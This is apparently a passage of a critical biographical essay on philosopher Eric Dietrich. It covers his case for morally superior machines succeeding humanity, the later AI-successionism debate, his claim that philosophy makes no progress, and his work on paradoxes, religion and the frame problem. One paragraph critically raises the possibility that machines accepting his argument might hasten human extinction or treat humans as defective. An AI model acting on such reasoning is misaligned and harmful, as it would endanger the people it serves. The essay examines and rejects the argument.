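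Even if Dietrich were right about where these behaviours come from, people might still be able to change them. Murder is on his list of ordinary human vices, yet some societies have had many times more of it than others. His example of slavery also counts against him. By his account, whole societies thought it perfectly decent 150 years ago and every country has now outlawed it, which is too short a time for evolution to have caused the change.

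### From intelligent machines to human extinction

Dietrich says that consciousness comes "for free" with human-level intelligence. He argues that humans are conscious machines with that level of intelligence, so any machine we build with the same intelligence is virtually certain to be conscious too. But human brains have many other features, and nobody knows which of them consciousness requires. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of brain waves, which seem closely linked to consciousness in humans and have no equivalent in existing AI systems.

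Chalmers also expected thinking machines to be conscious, but his reason was more careful. He argued that a system with the same detailed functional organisation as a conscious one must have the same experiences. Even this principle would not be enough to support Dietrich's claim, because a machine could be as intelligent as a person and be organised quite differently. Dietrich had also attacked one of the main arguments for the principle, Chalmers's "dancing qualia" thought experiment. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, his 1998 paper "Let's dance!", written with van Heuveln and M. Oshima, holds that the thought experiment fails.

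*Sisyphus's Boulder* creates a worse problem. If nobody can ever understand how a physical process produces consciousness, nobody can confirm that the new machines are conscious. Their behaviour would not prove it. In the 1998 review, Dietrich imagined his own zombie twin complaining about the cold and writing a review of a zombie Chalmers. A civilisation of unconscious machines might produce books on consciousness in the same way. Dietrich could reply that we cannot check other people's consciousness either, but other people are built like us. Humanity would be ending itself for successors that might feel nothing, which seems to merit far more caution than "virtually certain" allows.

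Dietrich's account of sympathy is circular. Early in the chapter, he makes sympathy part of the Copernican turn because he rejects Kant's view that reason alone could make someone moral. Later, he says that machines would get sympathy from the turn itself. If the turn requires sympathy, engineers have to supply it beforehand, and he does not say how. If sympathy is only a result of the turn, then reasoning alone is enough to make the turn, which is the view he rejected. He himself mentions that there are many intelligent evil people. They presumably know that others feel pain, and this has not made them care.

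Dietrich says only in a parenthesis that the machines would not kill us, which he claims follows from their moral superiority. But he also argues that once they exist, our existence will be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental", and that morality requires us to go extinct. A machine that accepted this argument would have a reason to hasten our extinction if people refused to cooperate. In the 2007 article he wrote that harming another being is only "normally" wrong, because a society of machines would have to deal with its bad or defective members. He did not explain why the machines would not treat humans as bad or defective too.

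Finally, a duty to build better beings does not oblige humans to disappear. Parents may hope that their children will be better people than they are without having a duty to die. If the problem is the harm humans do, a smaller population helped by the machines might do much less of it, a possibility Dietrich does not discuss. He also does not say how humanity would end, beyond hoping that it could leave "with some dignity".

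Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) offers a better argument for a similar conclusion, based on well-being instead of virtue. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial beings might be able to use them to live much better lives than ours. Shiller argues that if so, and if people now alive would lose little, we have strong moral reason to make artificial children instead of natural ones. Shiller thus explains why humans would need to make room, which Dietrich does not. Shiller's proposal is also milder. It involves smaller generations, without force or suicide, and perhaps a few human communities would remain. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do but does not insist that it is an obligation.

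Others deny that having better successors would be a reason for humans to go extinct. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They consider artificial successors only in case some other threat brings humanity close to extinction. The essay *why i am not a successionist* likewise supports building a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable, but not choosing one because it would be better. If they are right, Dietrich's claims about human vice would not show that humans should go extinct, even if all of them were true.

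### Weinberg's Problem

In a 2007 article, Dietrich wrote that he had received several objections to his proposal and that none of them worked. He spent much of the article on a new objection, which he called Weinberg's Problem after the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, "the more it also seems pointless".

The objection is that the machines, though conscious and capable of emotion, would lack wonder because of how they were educated. To keep them free of religious and ethnic prejudice, their builders would give them a purely scientific view of the world. Humans reached that view slowly, after centuries of awe and mystery, but the machines would have it from the start. They would always have known the sun as a large fusion reaction and would never have thought it a god. They would see some problems as harder than others but none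 as deep. Without wonder they would make no art and no profound science, and would spend their time being good and looking after the planet, which hardly seems worth the extinction of humanity.

Dietrich first replied that the objection assumes too close a connection between scientific materialism and a lack of wonder, and between wonder and doing art or science. He did not rely on this reply, because he thought science was already making the universe seem less meaningful to humans. His main reply was that the machines would discover philosophy. They would be unable to explain their own consciousness or reconcile their subjective view with the objective one. They would notice that Aristotle's biology is obsolete but that philosophers still argue with him. Some of them would ask why philosophical problems never go away, and Dietrich thought that asking such questions could lead them to feel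 wonder.

The reply makes good use of *Sisyphus's Boulder* by turning the problem that humans cannot solve into something for their successors to marvel at. It also anticipates his later book *Excellent Beauty*. But it shows only that the machines would have something to wonder at. A machine might record that consciousness is inexplicable and move on to the next problem, which is the behavior described in the objection. The reply also does little to answer the objection about art. *Should The Future Be Human?* suggests that science may be the easier part, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics.

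### Later debate over AI succession

Few published replies to Dietrich's argument seem to name him. Shiller defended nearly the same conclusion without citing him, and writing on AI succession from 2025 and 2026 shows little sign of Dietrich's influence, although the idea has become much more prominent. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Vox used the name "AI successionists" for people who hold the view Dietrich had been arguing for since 2001, that AI could become morally superior to us and should inherit the world, even if humans go extinct.

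In the abstract of his 2011 chapter, Dietrich put human-level AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. In late 2026, that estimate looks far too long. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found people in San Francisco discussing self-improving AI as perhaps only a few months away.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the word "successionism" makes the wish to replace humanity seem less common than it is. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley reject the label but still want posthumans to replace our biological species. They want to become these posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Dietrich's argument doesn't support that plan, because people who uploaded their minds unchanged would keep their evolved vices.

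## Unsolved philosophy, the history of AI's critics and his present role, 2011–2026

In his 2007 article on humanity's successors, Dietrich imagined machines asking why philosophical problems never go away. He gave his answer in 2011, in an issue of *Essays in Philosophy* that he edited with the logician Zach Weber. Readers had downloaded the paper 26,000 times by winter 2020, according to his Binghamton University staff directory entry, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Philosophy's Inertia* summarised it for a general audience.

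### Why philosophy does not advance

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, argued that philosophy is the same now as it was 3,000 years ago, apart from its vocabulary and its logic. He thought that no philosophical theory ever wins over the next generation, as a good scientific theory does. His complaint was not about philosophers refusing to change their minds, because scientists refuse too. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, a colleague at Binghamton, had argued for decades that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals, and had never persuaded Richard Dawkins or Daniel Dennett.

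Dietrich imagined Aristotle visiting a modern university. In a physics lecture, Aristotle learns that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum and that an astronaut has demonstrated this on the moon, and he faints. He faints again in biology. In a metaphysics class, however, he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to point out some errors. Dietrich saw the same contrast in what people read. Physicists learn relativity from modern textbooks because they accept the theory and no longer care how Einstein put it, whereas philosophers still argue about what Wittgenstein meant.

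Dietrich did not accept moral progress as a counterexample, though nearly everyone now knows that slavery is wrong. He credited activists and politicians with that progress and said that philosophers had to catch up, with a few exceptions such as John Stuart Mill on women's rights. In his view, philosophers' job was to explain why slavery is wrong, and they still disagree about that. He compared colleagues who insist that philosophy advances to patients with anosognosia, who are blind or paralysed and deny it. Like his diagnosis of computationalism's opponents in 2000, the comparison is a remark about motives and does not answer anyone's argument.

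His explanation built on two philosophers who share his pessimism. Thomas Nagel traced philosophical problems to a conflict between the subjective and objective points of view. For example, we seem to ourselves to act freely, but viewed objectively, our actions have causes like any other physical event. Colin McGinn thought the problems have solutions that human minds are not equipped to find. Dietrich widened Nagel's idea so that any two points of view could conflict.

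His example came from Saul Kripke. Philosophers used to say that a wooden desk could have been made of ice. Kripke pointed at the desk and replied that *this* desk could not have been, because a desk made of ice would have been a different desk. The answer depends on whether people think of it under the description "my desk" or think of the object itself. Kripke's argument had an enormous effect, but the older view soon had defenders again.

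Dietrich knew that his explanation was itself philosophy and so, by his own account, would convince nobody. He wrote that "we now know this much" about clashing points of view, but soon afterwards he wrote that nobody will ever know why philosophy fails to progress. In the heading above the second remark, he jokes that he is both right and wrong.

The Aristotle story partly assumes its own conclusion. Aristotle's physics and biology were philosophy when he wrote them, but as Bertrand Russell observed in 1912, people stop calling a subject philosophy once it yields definite knowledge. If so, the philosophy department is left with the problems nobody has solved yet, and it is no surprise that Aristotle feels at home there.

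*Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy* (2023), published in the journal *Synthese*, disputes a different assumption, that philosophers mainly aim at true answers. It argues that their primary aim, if they have one, is to understand the problems, and that they can understand a problem better while still disagreeing about how to solve it. Kripke's distinction between what is necessarily true and what we can know without investigating the world is a good example, since philosophers on both sides can now use it. Dietrich had dismissed such advances by asking where the true theories were, which assumes that only true theories count. Still, a person who worries about free will presumably wants to know whether we have it, and may not be satisfied with understanding the question better.

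### The narrower argument of 2023

In *Why Philosophy Makes No Progress*, Dietrich (2023) limited the claim to five problems that Nagel had discussed in 1979. They are whether life is absurd, whether we have free will and moral responsibility, what makes someone the same person over time, whether consciousness could be a brain process, and whether morality requires us always to do what is best overall. In each case, something appears true from the subjective point of view and false from the objective one. For instance, a life matters to the person living it but hardly seems to matter in a universe where the sun will eventually destroy the earth.

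Dietrich argued that no purely objective view exists, so always siding with the objective view would not solve the five problems. People reach an objective view by starting with an experience and removing what is peculiar to themselves. He imagined Bif, who sees a red square. She can then think of it as an object that others can see, and then as something that reflects light of 630 to 750 nanometres. She can leave out where she is standing and even what species she belongs to, but somebody still has to be doing the viewing. The subjective view also contains something objective, because it is a fact about the world that Bif is having this experience. Dietrich concluded that wanting objectivity without subjectivity is like wanting a square without corners. If solving the problems means getting rid of either view, nobody can solve them.

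This argument works against anyone who denies subjective experience, but much less well against an ordinary materialist. Every view of the world needs a viewer, but the viewer might be physical, and explaining how a physical thing comes to have a point of view does not require a view from nobody. Dietrich himself asked whether the subjective could be realised in the objective and answered "Possibly", provided that some kind of dualism survived. The link to ethics is even weaker, because two people could agree that experience cannot be eliminated and still disagree about whether to maximise the good.

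If both points of view are legitimate and they contradict each other, perhaps both are right, a conclusion Dietrich has drawn elsewhere. A dialetheia is a statement that is both true and false, and on his home page, *Eric Dietrich*, he writes that points of view can give rise to dialetheias, which he thinks are "as numerous as blackberries". In a 2020 article, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, he argued that realism and anti-realism are logical opposites and that each is both true and false. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so people who accept dialetheias need a logic that blocks this inference. A critic can avoid the contradiction without changing the logic, by treating each claim as true only from its own point of view. A church may be to the left of a tower from one street and to the right of it from another, and nobody thinks this is paradoxical. Dietrich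 needs both claims to be true without being relative to a point of view. In 2023, however, he called contradiction unacceptable.

### Paradoxes in science

Dietrich and Fields (2015), in *Science Generates Limit Paradoxes*, looked for dialetheias in science. They described two discoveries that seem to undermine the research that produced them. The first is apophenia, the human tendency to find meaningful patterns where there are none, such as faces in clouds or intentions in the movements of coloured rectangles. Psychologists have shown that people do this constantly. But science is also a human search for patterns, and we rely on it to separate real patterns from imaginary ones.

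The other discovery comes from physics. To do an experiment, scientists must draw a boundary between themselves and what they are observing. According to quantum theory, systems that interact become entangled, so that neither has a state of its own, and any boundary between them is an approximation. Checking how good the approximation is would take another experiment, which would require another boundary.

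Dietrich and Fields gave both cases a common form. Let *W* be everything that science currently accepts, including its assumptions, and let *d* be a new discovery that shows part of *W* to be false. In most scientific revolutions this part is small. Sometimes, however, *d* applies to everything, and the part it refutes grows until it includes all of *W*. Since *d* is itself in *W*, it must then be false as well as true. They showed that this pattern fits a scheme from the philosopher Graham Priest, which also covers Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. (If that set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is.)

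The argument depends on the step from part of *W* to all of it. Apophenia does not justify that step, because the fact that people sometimes see patterns that are not there is no evidence that every pattern is an illusion. Dietrich and Fields replied that any stopping point would be arbitrary, but failing to rule out a universal illusion does not show that there is one. The argument from physics is stronger, because quantum theory is meant to apply to everything. Still, an experimenter needs only a boundary accurate enough for the measurement, and Dietrich and Fields agreed that physicists achieve this in the laboratory.

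### *Excellent Beauty*

Dietrich and Fields also thought that apophenia and evolution together could explain why religions persist and why believers find so much evidence for them. Dietrich developed this idea in *Excellent Beauty* (2015), a book for general readers. In the publisher's extract, *The Beauty of Seeing More Than We Can Understand*, he calls religions "completely natural illusions" and says the mysteries worth taking seriously are the ones science reveals.

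Taede Smedes (2015) sets out the argument in his review of *Excellent Beauty* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. People are quick to detect agents, even where there are none, and invent stories to explain coincidences. Religion also helped people survive by holding early societies together. Dietrich thinks it now does far more harm than good and that people can be moral without it. But he also thinks that humans are both religious and scientific by nature, and that these two natures contradict each other. Since people cannot simply stop having religious feelings, he wants to give them something better to direct those feelings at.

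He offers three main examples of what he calls excellent beauties. The first is consciousness, which he believes science can never fully explain from the outside. By Smedes's account, he now accepts Chalmers's dualism, another change of position since *Sisyphus's Boulder*. The second is infinity. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. Given any list of infinite decimals, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so no list can contain every infinite decimal. The third is the strangeness of everyday life, which occupies a tiny range between the quantum and cosmic scales.

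Smedes accepts that science can inspire awe, has no objection in principle to criticising religion, and finds the book well written. He rejects the book's picture of religion as a set of false beliefs. Many people would say that religion consists first of practices, such as rituals, and that doctrines come from reflecting on them. If so, it is hard to see how thinking about infinity could replace religion. He prefers writers such as Ursula Goodenough and Chet Raymo, who find the sacred in nature without God and do not depend on what science has failed to explain. He also thinks the book has hardly any new ideas and came almost ten years too late.

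The point about practices is serious, because Dietrich explains why people believe in spirits, but a person may miss the singing and the company more than the spirits. Dietrich's own example of infinity supports Smedes's other complaint. Mathematicians completely understand the proof about real numbers, and it is still astonishing, so wonder does not depend on a lack of explanation.

### The frame problem and the halting problem

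In 2020 Dietrich returned to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant or what an action changes. In "When Science Confronts Philosophy", he examined mathematicians' claim to have resolved Zeno's paradoxes, psychologists' claim to have refuted scepticism by experiment, and AI researchers' claim to have solved the frame problem. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argued that none of these scientific solutions to philosophical problems works.

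Dietrich and Fields (2020) tried to show in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems* that nobody could solve the frame problem completely. The halting problem is to write a checker, a program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed that no such checker can exist. If one did, someone could use it to write a second program that takes a program's code, checks whether that program stops when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. When run on its own code, the second program would stop if the checker's answer were "runs forever" and run forever if the answer were "stops", so the checker would be wrong either way.

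Dietrich and Fields considered a finite agent in an environment larger than itself. Its memory cannot hold a full description of the environment, so part of the world is always hidden from it. To act well, it has to predict what will happen next in the hidden part too, because this will affect what it observes. That is their version of the frame problem. They then argued in both directions:

- If the agent cannot predict the next state of the world, then it does not know the algorithm the world is following or the world's present state. So it cannot build a halting checker.
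- If there is no halting checker, then even an agent with a full description of the present cannot tell whether its own next state will be one in which it halts. So it cannot predict what comes next.

Neither step is convincing. A halting checker receives the program and the input, so someone could build one without knowing about the hidden world. Turing's result concerns whether a program will *ever* stop, but anyone with a full description of a computer can find out whether it stops at the next step by working through that step.

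They also used Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it computes a given function. They concluded that no algorithm can pick out the programs that solve the frame problem. But no algorithm can pick out all the programs that add two numbers either, and such programs are easy to write. The lack of a general test for solutions therefore does not mean that there are none.

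The argument's premise is more secure than the equivalence. A finite agent cannot foresee everything its actions will affect, so any practical method is a heuristic that may fail without warning. Dietrich and Fields had said much the same when they proposed wanton inference, and they now cited climate change and antibiotic resistance as side effects that humans failed to foresee. If humans have not solved the frame problem either, the problem is a poor reason to think that machines cannot be intelligent.

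They extended the argument to quantum computers and to the question of which object a symbol refers to, which is close to Harnad's 1990 objection. They said no finite observer can settle that question.

### *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence*

The frame problem is also the subject of the last of the four disputes in *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Dietrich wrote the book with Fields, Bram van Heuveln, and the philosophers John Sullins of Sonoma State University and Robin Zebrowski of Beloit College. They call the disputes between philosophers and AI researchers the "AI wars". Tim Juvshik (2023) goes through the disputes chapter by chapter in a review of the book for *Teaching Philosophy*.

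The first war was about whether AI is possible. In his incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. The philosopher John Lucas argued that humans can see that the sentence is true and so are not machines. The five authors reply that he wrongly confined a machine to the language of the system, when it could also reason about that system from outside. They also discuss the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They read Turing as holding that a machine that passes is intelligent, and that a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

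The second war was about how to build a mind. The book covers behaviourists, who saw no need to talk about minds, and then four designs: symbol processing, neural networks, embodied cognition and dynamical systems. The third war was about meaning and included Searle's Chinese room argument. The fourth was about the frame problem, and the authors argue that AI researchers ignored the philosophical version of it and so built only systems that are good at one thing, such as the Go program AlphaGo.

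The book's account of meaning differs sharply from Dietrich's early work. In 1990 he thought that even a thermostat has states that are about something. He and his co-authors now hold that being about something consists in consciousness. They argue that the inner processes of a pencil-sharpening robot are not about pencils or anything else, because the robot is not conscious. This view is much closer to Searle's, though it leaves open whether a machine could be conscious.

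Juvshik thinks the book succeeds as a history and is best where the authors defend their own views, particularly in a chapter on whether a robot would need a body to be an ethical agent. The chapter on the ethics of current AI disappoints him most, because it covers only autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. He also complains of uneven writing, many typos and a two-page index, and regrets that the book came out before ChatGPT.

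The first edition of *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* was built around a lull. In an abstract posted by his university, Sullins (2020) wrote that the AI wars were "mostly quiet now". The bookseller Lehmanns listed the second edition, with the same five authors, for 8 January 2026. It has a new part called "Generative Models Reignite Old Controversies", which opens with the question of why the new AI is surprising. The part's three chapters cover representation and meaning in large language models, whether these models have changed the debate about consciousness, and sustainability, treated as a new ethical issue raised by generative AI. The publisher also promised material on computational creativity and on the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at machines that look almost human.

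The first two of these chapters are hard to separate if the authors keep their earlier view of meaning. On that view, a language model could mean something by its sentences only if it were conscious, however well it used them. On Dietrich's 1990 view, a good computational explanation of the model would have been enough for it to mean something by them.

### Present posts

The publisher of the 2026 edition describes Dietrich as Professor of Philosophy at Binghamton. Binghamton University's directory also lists him in philosophy, with teaching interests that include epistemology, disagreement and the philosophy of artificial intelligence. The undated entry describes the second edition as due "next year", so it was probably current in 2025.

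His position at the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence (JETAI) is less certain. Dietrich writes on his home page that he runs the journal, and *Eric Dietrich*, a profile on the website of ProSocial World, an organisation that studies cooperation, calls him the journal's founding editor and current editor-in-chief. Neither page is dated. Taylor and Francis's page for the journal refers authors to the editor-in-chief without giving a name, so it does not confirm that he still held the post in 2026.
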